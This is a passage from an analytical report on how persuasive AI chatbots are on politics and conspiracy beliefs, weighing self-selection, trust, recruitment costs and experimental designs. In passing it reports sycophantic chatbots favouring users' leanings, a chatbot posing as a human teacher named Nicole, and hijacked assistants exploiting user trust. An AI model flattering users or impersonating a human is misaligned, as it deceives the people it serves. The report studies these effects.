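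Self-selection by trust in AI would concentrate the risk, because people who trust chatbots are persuaded more and presumably use them more. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments on conspiracy theories, in which 2,594 participants rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale before the conversation. For each extra point of trust, belief fell by about 2.1 points more. If that relationship holds across the whole scale, belief fell by about 13 points more among the most trusting people than among the least trusting. Even among people one standard deviation below average in trust, the chatbot reduced belief by 10.7 points. In the election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, effects were also larger on people who trusted AI, but still significant on people who didn't.

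These are correlations, because the researchers didn't assign participants' level of trust. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) came closer to manipulating it. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves, and had ChatGPT argue for the view that most academic economists hold. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

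Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less (95% confidence interval: 16% to 40%). People who saw this warning also wrote more, argued back more, and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. Their belief about the chatbot therefore affected both how much they changed their minds and whether they wanted to use AI this way again. This could produce a positive covariance between dose and susceptibility, with the people who are easiest to persuade also using AI more.

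The warning may have removed more than 28% of ChatGPT's effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who had just agreed with a misconception, and some of them would have agreed less the second time even without a conversation. In *Just the Facts*, belief also fell in a control group that chatted about something unrelated, by about a tenth as much as in the treatment group. If the same was true in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT's real effect without a warning was about 1.08 points, and the warning removed 31% of it.

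People seem less bothered by simply knowing that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. Costello and colleagues told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and belief still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 under the standard instructions. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so the warning might have had a modest effect that they missed.

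There is less evidence on knowledge. Lin and colleagues found smaller effects on people who were more involved in politics, as Zaller's resistance axiom predicts. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among people who knew less, but it is hard to infer the AI's own effect on either group from that lead. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no sign that knowing more about the topic changed the effect of their warning. The evidence on age is even less clear. Older participants moved somewhat less in the election experiments, but Costello and colleagues found no difference by age.

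In these experiments, frequent AI users are the closest match to people who choose to talk to AI. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans several decisions, such as how to invest some money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for a few minutes or went straight to the final choice. The chatbot was sycophantic by the study's measure, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if that argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet on average the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings, apparently because the chatbot also told them things they hadn't considered. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted the opposite.

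People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than other people did. So they may be more susceptible than average, as the concentration view holds, but here the influence was mostly towards moderation, which is mildly reassuring about sycophancy. The moderating effect shrank when the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, leaving participants' choices about as polarised as those of people who had not talked to a chatbot. A decision about sharing three dollars with a stranger is also very different from a suspicion about one's coworkers, because the participant has little invested in the decision and the conversation ends after four minutes.

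Susceptibility can also be a good thing, since some of the people who change their minds most may do so because they are thinking well. Costello and colleagues found that people who scored higher on open-mindedness, meaning a willingness to revise beliefs in light of evidence, gave up more of their belief in a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by about 3.7 more points for each standard deviation of open-mindedness. They measured open-mindedness twelve days after the conversation, so being persuaded may have affected the scores, although people who had argued with the AI about their theory scored no higher than the control group.

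The 2025 experiments provide another reason to think that people differ little in how they respond to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of the models information about the participant, including their initial attitude and the reasons for it, but this added only 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5 points. The researchers took this as support for theories in which people respond in much the same way to different messages.

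That conclusion is sound for choosing messages, but it doesn't show how much people differ in susceptibility. Suppose either of two arguments would move one person 2 points and another person 30. Personalisation would gain nothing, even though the second person is fifteen times as susceptible as the first. A small benefit from personalisation is therefore little evidence either way on whether a highly susceptible minority exists.

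Still, if only one person in fifty chooses to talk to the AI, those people would have to be fifty times as easy to persuade to offset the smaller reach, and none of the measured differences comes close to that. Prior stance and trust might make one group two or three times as easy to persuade as another. At least for a single political conversation, this supports the discount view's fourth premise, that the people who choose to talk to an AI are not susceptible enough to make up for everyone who stays away. The concentration view relies on other traits, particularly loneliness, isolation and a tendency to form confident beliefs on little evidence. A question about trust in AI is at best a crude measure of them.

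### Participants are volunteers too

Participants in these experiments volunteered before researchers assigned them to a condition. They signed up to a panel such as Prolific or CloudResearch, which pays people to complete studies, and then accepted a particular study. Strictly speaking, the experiments estimate the average treatment effect among people who volunteer in this way.

In the peer-review file for the American election study, a referee pointed out that participants knew they would be talking to an AI, and that people who choose to spend several minutes doing that "may be more open to new arguments". The referee added that distraction and cynicism would hinder persuasion in a real campaign. Lin and colleagues agreed and added a caveat to the paper that people who join panels and choose AI studies may show larger effects than people who don't. In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged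 the same limitation more cautiously, saying only that people who would not opt in may respond differently.

If the referee is right, the published averages are too high for the general public, which adds to the case for discounting them. The size of this further discount depends on how much AI conversations would change the views of people who refuse to take part, which no experiment on panel members alone can measure.

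People who drop out pose a similar problem. Of the 2,457 Americans who completed the questions before the conversation in Lin and colleagues' study, 2,306 finished. About equal shares dropped out of each group, so the comparison between groups is still fair. But we don't know how the other 151 would have responded if they had stayed, and another referee suspected that people who stay may be more receptive to chatbots. However, participants in the 2025 British experiments could leave after two turns and keep their fee, yet they stayed for an average of seven, so people don't seem especially eager to leave a conversation once they have started it.

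Panel samples could overstate the average effect but understate the worst effects, which the concentration view expects to fall on a minority. Someone who is losing touch with reality, or who spends most of the night talking to a companion chatbot, may not be filling in surveys for £12 an hour. If they do join a study, the researchers' quality checks may remove them. Conlon and Schwardmann screened out 13.6% of people for failing attention or comprehension questions. Costello and colleagues excluded mobile phone users and people whose writing looked incoherent or careless. These checks are sensible ways to get clean data, but the confusion or exhaustion that makes someone fail them might also make that person vulnerable.

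### Why a broad sample misses a small group

Even a representative sample might not reveal a susceptible minority. Suppose that half of an experiment's 5,000 participants talk to a persuasive chatbot, the other half have a neutral conversation, and everyone then rates a belief from 0 to 100. The ratings have a standard deviation of 25, close to the 24.6 found in one group in *Just the Facts* after the conversation.

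A subgroup that makes up 1% of the sample has 50 members, about 25 in each arm. The standard error of the difference between two groups of size *n* is the standard deviation multiplied by √(2/*n*). With a standard deviation of 25 points and 25 people per arm, that is 25 × √(2/25), or about 7 points. At the usual 5% significance level, the study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, or about 20 points, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

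| Group's share of the sample | People per arm | Standard error (points) | Effect the study would detect 80% of the time (points) | What a 15-point effect in this group adds to the overall mean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 7.1 | 20 | 0.15 |
| 2% | 50 | 5.0 | 14 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 250 | 2.2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Everyone | 2,500 | 0.7 | 2 | 15 |

The overall mean would not reveal such an effect either. If the chatbot moves the 1% by 15 points and nobody else, the mean rises by 0.15 points, which is too small to detect when the standard error of the mean difference is 0.7.

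Most researchers adjust for each person's initial rating, which removes much of the variation and lets them detect smaller effects. If the first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the remaining standard deviation is 15 and the detectable effect in the 1% group falls to about 12 points. Recruiting more people also helps. In a representative sample the size of the 2025 British study, a 1% group would have about 770 members, more than enough to detect an effect of that size.

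But all this assumes that the researchers thought to ask, before the conversation, the question that identifies the group. If isolation makes people susceptible and the questionnaire asks only about age, party and education, the isolated participants are spread across every category, and the large effects on them are hidden in each category's average.

Testing many characteristics creates a different problem, which is false positives. If researchers test 14 characteristics that make no difference, and the tests are independent, they have about an even chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level. *Just the Facts* contains a likely example. In one experiment, the AI reduced women's belief in conspiracy theories by 8.3 points more than men's (p = 0.003), but the difference did not appear in the three other experiments that Costello and colleagues checked.

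The election paper had both problems. A referee complained that it presented exploratory comparisons between groups as firmer than they were, and that some groups were very small. One analysis of a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics relied on 99 strong opponents. A group that size is about 2% of the hypothetical sample of 5,000, and with a standard deviation of 25, the standard error is about 5 points. The final version of the supplement labels the comparisons as exploratory. The findings on age, trust and political involvement are therefore worth following up but not settled, though the conspiracy experiments independently support the one on trust.

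### Why before-and-after changes don't reveal individual effects

Every participant rates the belief twice, but the difference between the two ratings measures how much that person changed, not how much the chatbot affected them. The chatbot's effect on a person is the difference between the rating they gave after the conversation and the rating they would have given at the same moment without it. Nobody can observe both of those ratings, so researchers can't avoid subgroups by looking for individuals whose ratings changed a lot.

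People's answers vary even when nothing has changed their minds. Suppose each rating includes a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of about 14. In a sample of 5,000 people whom the chatbot doesn't affect, more than 100 would appear to have moved at least 28 points towards its position, so a large change in one person's rating isn't good evidence that the chatbot persuaded them.

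People's starting answers also affect how much they appear to change. In Canada, Lin and colleagues asked Mark Carney's supporters, before and after they talked to the pro-Carney chatbot, how likely they were to vote. The average rose by 5.4 points among those who had initially answered below 100% and fell by 1.2 points among those who had answered 100%. Both changes could have occurred without the chatbot motivating the first group or discouraging the second, because people at 100% can't go up, and people who happen to give a low answer the first time tend to give a higher one the second. Carney supporters who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot under its standard instructions differed by less than half a point from those who talked to the opposing chatbot, and that difference could easily have been chance.

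A control group solves this problem for averages, because random errors and drift affect both groups equally. It can also show whether more people crossed a threshold than would have anyway. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, 23% of those who had believed a conspiracy theory were on the disbelieving side of the scale after the standard dialogue, compared with 1.5% in the control group. So the AI caused most of the crossings, though nobody can say for certain which of the 75 people would have crossed without it.

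Even a perfect comparison between groups doesn't show how much the effect varies from person to person. If half the control group ends with a rating of 40 and half with 60, and the chatbot group ends the same way, the chatbot may have moved nobody. It may also have moved everyone who would have been at 40 up to 60, and everyone who would have been at 60 down to 40. If the chatbot group's ratings are more widely spread than the control group's, the effect must differ between people, so the spread is worth checking. But equal spread would not prove that everyone responded alike.

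### Developers' own tests

This matters to AI companies because they test models for manipulation before and after release. Both measures in Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* are effectively averages. The frequency of manipulative cues is a rate across conversations, and a change in belief can be attributed to the model only by comparing groups of people. These measures can show that one model is more manipulative than another, but they can't show that a model is safe for the most susceptible 1% of its users, for the same reasons that a political experiment can't.

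To study the few people most strongly affected, a developer would need a different design. It could recruit several hundred people who are isolated or already use chatbots heavily, assign them to different versions of the chatbot with suitable safeguards, and report how many in each group passed a threshold fixed in advance, such as acting on a false belief. This would cost more per participant than a general panel and raise harder ethical questions, because the study might hurt the people most worth studying.

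## Recruitment tests and surveys: who agrees to talk, and who already does

Because a campaign can't assign voters to its chatbot, it has to find them, interest them and keep them typing. In early 2025, Chen and colleagues tested how hard this is by advertising a political chatbot through Meta, Facebook's owner, and counting how many people talked to it. People were free to ignore the advertisements, and nearly everyone who saw them did, which makes this test the best direct evidence for the discount view.

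### A chatbot about as persuasive as a video

Chen and colleagues first compared the chatbot with campaign videos under forced exposure. In the tuition experiment described earlier, 5,198 Prolific members either watched an unrelated video, watched a teacher talk for three minutes about undocumented students who couldn't afford college, or talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chatbot introduced itself as an AI to about half of the people it talked to, and to the rest it posed as Nicole, a 34-year-old teacher from El Paso. Posing as Nicole made no difference to how much people's views changed.

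Support for in-state tuition rose by about 16 percentage points after either the chatbot or the video, and about 7 of those points remained five weeks later. The lasting effect was smaller on two related questions about help with college costs. Across all three questions, the lasting effect of the chatbot and the video averaged about 5 points each, and Chen and colleagues used that figure in their cost estimates.

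Three minutes is long for a political advertisement, so a second experiment with 5,267 people used real campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds, along with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The chatbot moved people 12.5 points against a higher minimum wage, compared with 9.7 for the video. On letting transgender people use the restroom that matches the gender they live as, the video moved people more, by 9.8 points compared with 6.0. On tuition the two effects were about equal, at 20 and 19 points. Over the three issues combined, the chatbot had no advantage.

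Chen and colleagues found in August 2025 that newer models moved people 20 points on tuition, compared with 13.5 for a short video. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already moved people 20 points in March, when the video moved them 19, so the chatbots' lead grew because the video's effect fell. The comparison is rough, since the studies recruited different people and gave the chatbots different instructions, but it gives little reason to think that a conversation about tuition had become more valuable to a campaign between March and August.

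### From 8,253 people to 73 conversations

The first Meta advertisement, in February 2025, invited people to talk to a chatbot and offered nothing in return. It cost about $200, reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks, but only 55 people (0.4% of the accounts reached) wrote anything to the chatbot.

In March, Chen and colleagues offered a $1 gift card for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 248 took the survey, 102 wrote at least one message, and 73 (0.9%) wrote two or more. To collect the gift card, 168 people left an email address, so at least 66 of them claimed it without writing a message. People who wrote nothing saw only the chatbot's opening line, which contained no argument.

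If the conversation raises support by 5 percentage points, a campaign gains about 4 supporters for every 10,000 people who see the paid advertisement, because only about 88 of them opt in. It would gain 500 if all 10,000 were assigned to the same conversation. Even if all 88 changed sides, the campaign would gain less than a fifth of that number, so greater susceptibility among people who opt in could not make up for the low opt-in rate.

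The 0.9% comes from a two-day test that spent less than $100 on advertising. With only 73 responses, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 1.1%. A professional campaign might get a higher rate, since it would try dozens of advertisements and keep the best one. But people tend to respond more readily to a university than to other sponsors, so Chen and colleagues thought their result might be an upper bound for Meta. Even a response rate ten times as high would leave more than nine in ten people unreached.

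Their test is much weaker evidence about the people who did respond. Chen and colleagues assumed that the conversation would persuade the Meta recruits as much as it had persuaded the panel members. But when they compared transcripts, they found that panel members were more persuadable or more willing to engage, so four supporters per 10,000 may be an overestimate. They call these supporters votes, which overstates the effect too, since views of a candidate are usually harder to change than views of a tuition policy. In the American election experiment, chatbots arguing for opposing candidates left voters only 3 points apart.

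### What a vote costs

Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs between $48 and $74 per vote, compared with $100 for a video advertisement. They divided the cost of getting one person to talk by 0.05 votes per conversation. That cost was $3.68 through the unpaid Meta advertisement, $2.64 through the paid one and $2.39 through Prolific, which gives $74, $53 and $48 per vote. The $53 figure counts all 102 people who wrote at least one message. If only the 73 who wrote two or more count, it rises to about $73, almost the same as for the unpaid Meta advertisement.

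For the video, Chen and colleagues began with the same lasting effect of 5 points but did not expect it to hold outside a survey. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's measured effect would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube ad. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used 1%, arguing that real campaigns often barely move voters and that experts are overconfident about persuasion. That reduces the video's effect to 0.05 points, or one vote per 2,000 views. At $50 per thousand views, a price they got from practitioners, each vote costs $100.

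They did not discount the chatbot's effect at all. The comparison comes out very differently under other assumptions:

| Assumption | Cost per vote, video | Cost per vote, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Video keeps 1% of its effect, chatbot keeps all of it | $100 | $48–$74 |
| Video keeps 14%, chatbot keeps all of it | $7 | $48–$74 |
| Both keep 14% | $7 | $340–$530 |
| Video keeps 1% but costs what Google quotes ($2.70–$8.10 per thousand views) | $5–$16 | $48–$74 |

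The video becomes as cheap as the cheapest chatbot if it keeps just over 2% of its measured effect, and only the most pessimistic of the experts expected it to keep less than that.

The video probably needs a larger discount than the chatbot, because an advertiser pays for every screen on which it plays, including those nobody is watching. The chatbot's cost is divided only among people who wrote something, so it already accounts for most of the inattention. But the chatbot still needs some discount, because someone who types two short messages for a dollar may be less attentive than a panel member whom researchers asked to have a proper conversation.

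For a risk assessment, it can be sensible to choose assumptions that make the chatbot look as dangerous as possible, because it is reassuring if the risk still looks manageable. But the resulting figures are poor estimates of what persuasion costs. Simon cites them while explaining that persuasion is now very cheap, at least in theory, and they can't support that claim. Generating the replies costs only about five cents per conversation, and almost all the rest of the money goes on getting someone to talk.

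The version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* keeps the same conclusion. It gives a range of $48 to $75 and lists 5,150 participants in the first experiment, according to *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026). The earlier version listed 5,198, although the four groups in its appendix add up to 5,150.

Chen and colleagues also argue that chatbots are harder to scale up. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to every one of them would win about 5,500 votes. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes if the video keeps 1% of its effect. That is 5 votes per 10,000 people reached, almost the same as the 4 per 10,000 for the chatbot with Meta recruitment. The video has a clear advantage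 in scale only if it keeps more than 1%. If it keeps 14%, the experts' median, the same month would win about 290,000 votes.

The recruitment figures support the discount view more firmly than the cost comparison does, because the number of people who turned up was observed, while the $100 is mostly an assumption about videos.

### What people say they would do

An advertisement for a political chatbot can fail because people dislike the idea of talking to one, or because they are busy with something else. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, studied the first possibility. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political issue that mattered to them, then to imagine being contacted by a campaign on the other side. Some participants imagined a human campaigner and others an AI chatbot. The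 campaigner or chatbot either offered information and answered questions, or openly used persuasion techniques to change their mind.

Participants then rated how interested they would be in taking part, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). The average was 3.58 in the United States and 3.80 in the United Kingdom, a little below the midpoint of 4. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2 points in each country, so a fair number of people must have been quite interested.

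Interest was almost the same whether the campaigner was a human or a chatbot. The gap was 0.02 points in the United States and 0.03 in the United Kingdom, and neither was distinguishable from zero. An open attempt to persuade lowered interest by 0.18 points in the United States, which could have been chance, and by 0.23 in the United Kingdom, which probably wasn't. The British drop came almost entirely from people who imagined a human campaigner. Their interest fell by about 0.43 points, compared with about 0.03 among those who imagined a chatbot.

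Reluctance to talk to a machine therefore doesn't seem to explain the poor response on Meta. People are lukewarm about discussing politics with the other side, whether with a human or a chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that interest was already too low for the chatbot to reduce it much further. If so, people might mind a chatbot more when a campaign they agree with contacts them, which the experiment did not test.

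People did find the campaign's approach less acceptable when it used a chatbot, by a little over half a point on the seven-point scale in both countries, and thought worse of the organisation behind it by about as much. They also said they would be more likely to avoid or block such campaigns in future. A campaign that counted only completed conversations would miss these reactions. They matter most for dose, because a voter who blocks the sender after one conversation won't have a second.

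In the United Kingdom, people who avoided talking about politics with those they disagreed with were relatively more willing to talk to a chatbot than to a human. The American results pointed the same way but were less certain. A chatbot might therefore reach some people who would refuse to talk to a canvasser. In the United States, but not in the United Kingdom, people who saw AI as risky were less willing to talk to the chatbot than to a human. If people who worry less about AI also trust it more, American volunteers would tend to be the kind of people whom chatbots persuaded more in the assigned conversations. That would make the covariance between engagement and effect more positive, but this study can't show by how much, because nobody in it talked to a chatbot.

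People's interest in a hypothetical conversation is a poor guide to whether they would have one. The survey participants were paid panel members who had just spent time thinking about an issue they cared about, and answering "5 out of 7" did not commit them to talking. On Meta, where people had to stop scrolling and start typing, only about one in eighty did so, even when offered a dollar. The survey is more useful for comparing kinds of outreach than for predicting how many people would respond to any of them.

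### Attention, and the influence nobody has found

Simon and Tappin both treat attention as the limiting factor, and Simon adds that changing a view someone has already formed is even harder than getting their attention. The same limits apply to benign uses. A health service with a very persuasive anti-smoking chatbot would still have to get smokers to open it.

The recruitment figures fit the claim in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that exposure varies far more than persuasive power. The most persuasive of the newest models that Chen and colleagues tested had about 1.6 times the effect of the least persuasive. The share of people who wrote anything to the chatbot more than tripled between the two Meta advertisements, from 0.4% to 1.2%. The advertisements ran a month apart, so the dollar may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a campaign with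 money to spend would probably gain more from improving how it recruits people than from switching to a more persuasive model.

Proponents of the discount view can add that large effects are hard to find outside experiments. The UK AI Security Institute reports little evidence so far that anyone is using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously at scale, though it warns that this may change. How much this counts depends on how likely investigators would be to notice. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a hidden campaign is under way. If investigators would detect it 90% of the time, finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 9%, but if they would detect it only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 44%.

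A large campaign would be fairly easy to notice because it would have to buy advertisements or send millions of messages, and some recipients would complain or publish screenshots. If it moved a whole country by 5 points, pollsters would see the change, even if they argued about the cause. The lack of any such case is reasonable evidence that nobody has yet persuaded people on that scale.

It is weak evidence against smaller effects. The 57,000 votes that Chen and colleagues projected for Meta are about 0.04% of the 130 million adults who would see the advertisement. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could not reliably detect even a shift seventy times larger. Yet 57,000 votes in the right places could decide a close election. Searching for malicious campaigns would also miss a chatbot that gave biased answers by accident. And neither opinion polls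 nor investigations of propaganda would reveal a few thousand people whose beliefs had changed dangerously in private conversations.

### People who are already asking

All of this concerns a persuader who has to attract an audience. The main reply to the attention argument is that many people already talk to chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a ballot measure has already started a conversation, which the Meta advertisement failed to get 99% of people to do. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT, Gemini and four other chatbot services had a combined 121 million daily users as early as March 2025. Those people came for help with homework, code, recipes or a difficult email, and no campaign had to pay for their attention.

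Choosing to talk to a campaign's chatbot is different from choosing to use a general-purpose assistant. Someone who answers a campaign's advertisement knows roughly what the chatbot is for and can decline. Someone who asks an assistant which party has the better housing policy has chosen the assistant, and perhaps the topic, without agreeing to let it change their vote. The low response on Meta is therefore good evidence about people's willingness to talk to a campaign's chatbot, but almost no evidence about their use of general-purpose assistants.

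Suppose that 5% of 130 million adults ask a chatbot about an election, and that its answers move them by 1 point in the same direction. That makes 65,000 votes, more than the Meta campaign would win, although each conversation has a fifth of the effect. These numbers are invented, but they show that an assistant with a slight bias could matter more than a very persuasive campaign chatbot that few people use.

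Surveys of how many voters use chatbots for election advice can supply the 5%, but not the 1 point. Even the 5% needs careful reading, because a person who asked where to vote and a person who asked whom to vote for might both say they had used AI for election information. Only the second gave the chatbot much chance to influence their vote. It would also help to know whether respondents had made up their minds before asking, and whether they checked the answer elsewhere.

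Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading language models and found that the models substantially influenced their opinions. The researchers compared this influence with the results of Deliberative Polls, in which people give their opinions before and after an organised discussion of an issue. Influence can be beneficial, as when a voter leaves the conversation better informed. Researchers arranged the conversations in this experiment too, so it doesn't measure how many people would have started one themselves or how much their own questions would have shaped the answers.

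People who ask an assistant for advice may have less settled opinions than those who answer a campaign's advertisement. Someone who asks for help the night before an election may be undecided, know little about the candidates and want someone to settle the matter. On Zaller's model, such a voter is less able to spot arguments that conflict with their values. Their opinions can also shift further than a committed supporter's. These are reasons to expect a more positive covariance for election advice than for campaign chatbots, although people who bother to ask may also be unusually careful to check what they hear.

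Warnings could also protect them less. In the British half of Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, declaring an intention to persuade lowered people's interest in talking to a human campaigner. An assistant that declares no such intention doesn't give people that reason to refuse. The experiment with warnings about ChatGPT found that a reputation for political bias can weaken a chatbot's influence, but users have to hear about the bias first.

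This route also has limits, because a campaign that can buy an advertisement can't decide what someone else's assistant will answer. The company that runs the assistant can, and so can anyone who gains control of it. Chen and colleagues warn that as people come to treat AI agents as authorities on elections, malicious actors who take over those systems could exploit that trust. The danger therefore depends on a few companies and their security, whereas the attention argument concerns what millions of voters will tolerate.

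Without such control, an assistant's influence may produce little net shift. If it mostly tells both left-wing and right-wing users that they are right, it can make both groups more certain while leaving the vote unchanged. The discount view would then be correct about the election. But an individual user could still become much more certain of something false, and an opposite shift in someone else's beliefs would not correct that.

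The two routes differ most in the cost of repeated exposure. Chen and colleagues note that a campaign would find it expensive to get voters to use a chatbot over a long period. At the price of the paid Meta advertisement, recruiting one person a hundred separate times would cost $264, even if that person kept responding. Users of a companion app come back without being recruited again, and some of them pay to use it.

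## Experiments that let participants choose their exposure

Political scientists have several ways to estimate how much a chatbot would persuade the people who choose to talk to it. The discount view and the concentration view differ most on this number, and neither recruitment tests nor experiments with assigned conversations measure it. Researchers let some participants choose their own exposure and randomly assign others for comparison. Almost all of these experiments used news articles, television or advertisements, and very few involved AI, so their methods apply to chatbots better than their results do.

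### How three averages reveal the effect on selectors

Gaines and Kuklinski proposed adding a choice group to the usual experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to a treated group that gets the message, a control group that doesn't, or a choice group whose members decide whether to get it.

Let *a* be the share of people who would choose the message. Researchers can see who these people are only in the choice group, but random assignment puts roughly the same share of them in every group. People who would decline the message go without it in both the choice group and the control group, so they contribute nothing to the difference between the two averages. The selectors get the message in the choice group and not in the control group. The difference between the averages is therefore *a* × the effect on selectors, and dividing by *a* gives:

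**effect on selectors = (choice-group mean − control mean) / a**

The treated group and the choice group differ only in the people who would decline, because the selectors get the message in both. They make up a share 1 − *a*, so:

**effect on everyone else = (treated mean − choice-group mean) / (1 − a)**

Suppose the control group averages 50 on a 100-point scale, the treated group averages 55, and a tenth of people choose the message.

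| Choice-group mean | Effect on selectors | Effect on everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 / 0.1 = 10 | 4 / 0.9 = 4.4 |
| 50.2 | 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 | 4.8 / 0.9 = 5.3 |

An ordinary experiment would produce only the 50 and the 55, and the average effect of 5 points is consistent with both rows. If the choice group averages 51, the effect on selectors is twice the average effect, so the covariance between engagement and effect is positive. If it averages 50.2, the effect on selectors is less than half the average, so the covariance is negative.

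Like the covariance identity, the subtraction assumes that a message works equally well whether or not people chose it. It also assumes that people who decline the message spend the time the same way the control group does. If they read something else that changes their minds, the formula will wrongly count that change as an effect of the message on selectors.

Comparing people who chose a message with people who declined it can badly misestimate the message's effect, as Gaines and Kuklinski's study of attack advertisements shows. Participants rated Barack Obama and John McCain on a scale from cold to warm. The software package *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments* includes the data. Democrats who chose to see the advertisement gave McCain an average rating of 27.9, and those who declined gave him 25.6, which would suggest that the advertisement made people like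 him slightly more. But Democrats in the choice group averaged 26.5 overall, compared with 30.6 in the control group. Since 41% of the choice group chose the advertisement, its estimated effect on selectors is about −10 points (the difference of −4.1 divided by 0.41).

That estimate has a standard error of 9.7 points, so the true effect could easily have been zero or twice as large. For both parties and both candidates, the estimated effect was larger on selectors than on everyone else, as the concentration view predicts, but none of these estimates was distinguishable from zero.

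Dividing by a small share of choosers magnifies any error in the estimate. For a study that puts half its *N* participants in the choice group and a quarter in each of the others, Srinivasan calculates a standard error of √6 × σ / (*a*√*N*), where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and *a* is the share who choose the message. With 5,000 people, a standard deviation of 25 and a tenth of people choosing the message, the standard error is 8.7 points, so the study could not reliably distinguish the 10 in the table from the 2. Detecting a 10-point effect on selectors 80% of the time would take about 29,000 people, or about 3.6 million if only 0.9% chose the conversation, as in the paid Meta test. The design is least precise where reach is low, which is the situation the discount view describes.

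### Choosing between news articles

Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson brought choice into research on partisan television in their 2013 book *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?*. In one of its two designs, as described in *Persuading the enemy* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues, 2019), the researchers assigned half the participants to liberal, conservative or entertainment programming and let the other half choose among the same three. Comparing the two groups shows how much influence changes when people are free to watch something else. But the researchers couldn't separate the effects on people who would choose different programmes, because the choice group included viewers of two political programmes that pulled in opposite directions, and the assigned group was never asked what they would have picked.

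In the other design, Arceneaux and Johnson first asked participants which programme they would prefer, then assigned them one. Nobody made a real choice, so the results depend on people knowing what they would have watched. *Media Measurement Matters*, by Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues, cites the book as evidence that the influence of partisan media depends on how much news people normally consume and whether it affirms or challenges their views.

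Leeper also found different effects on people inclined to choose different messages, and adds that these choices are complicated, which makes it hard to sort people neatly into selectors and everyone else.

De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues combined the two older designs. They asked 7,298 Americans whether they would choose Fox News (which leans right), MSNBC (which leans left) or the Food Network. After some unrelated questions and tasks, a random half chose an article to read, and the researchers assigned an article to each person in the other half. The Fox and MSNBC articles were nearly identical, except that one opposed legalising marijuana and the other supported it. The researchers combined ten questions about drug policy into a score, which we rescale to run from 0 for the most liberal answers to 100 for the most conservative.

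Among people who preferred entertainment, those assigned the Fox article gave answers 4 points more conservative than those assigned the MSNBC article. The difference was 3.5 points among people who preferred Fox and 1.8 points among people who preferred MSNBC, though the 1.8-point difference could have been chance. So people who wanted partisan news moved no further than people who preferred entertainment. This supports the discount view's premise that people who choose their exposure are not unusually susceptible to it, although the three estimates are too close together to rank with confidence.

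The choice group also shows that comparing audiences can be misleading. People who chose and read Fox scored 16 points more conservative than people who chose and read MSNBC. If the Fox group had read the MSNBC article instead, their average would have been about 3.5 points lower, leaving a gap of about 12.5 points. Most of the gap therefore existed before anyone read the articles, though years of watching Fox or MSNBC may have helped create it.

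These estimates for each group rely on what people said they would choose. When given a real choice later in the survey, 81% to 84% of each group picked the source they had named. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues calculated that, among people who preferred entertainment, the true effect could be zero if the average answers of those who named a source and those who actually chose it differed by 2 points, or by 1 point after allowing for sampling error. They concluded that their findings could hold if the mismatch between stated and actual choices was modest, but not if it was large.

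Choices within a survey can agree closely with each other and still be only a rough guide to what people do at home. Wittenberg and colleagues ran a similar experiment on education policy with 3,513 people, nearly all of whom had let a company track their web browsing. Most participants chose the source they had named earlier. But of those whose browsing over the previous month leaned most conservative, only 64% had named Fox as their preference.

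Wittenberg and colleagues also divided people by the share of their web visits that went to news. In the lowest third, where news made up less than 7% of visits, articles from both Fox and MSNBC moved people towards their own side. In the middle and highest thirds, the researchers could not detect an effect. If the lightest users of chatbots also responded most, dose and susceptibility would have a negative covariance, and heavy users would be less of a worry than the concentration view suggests.

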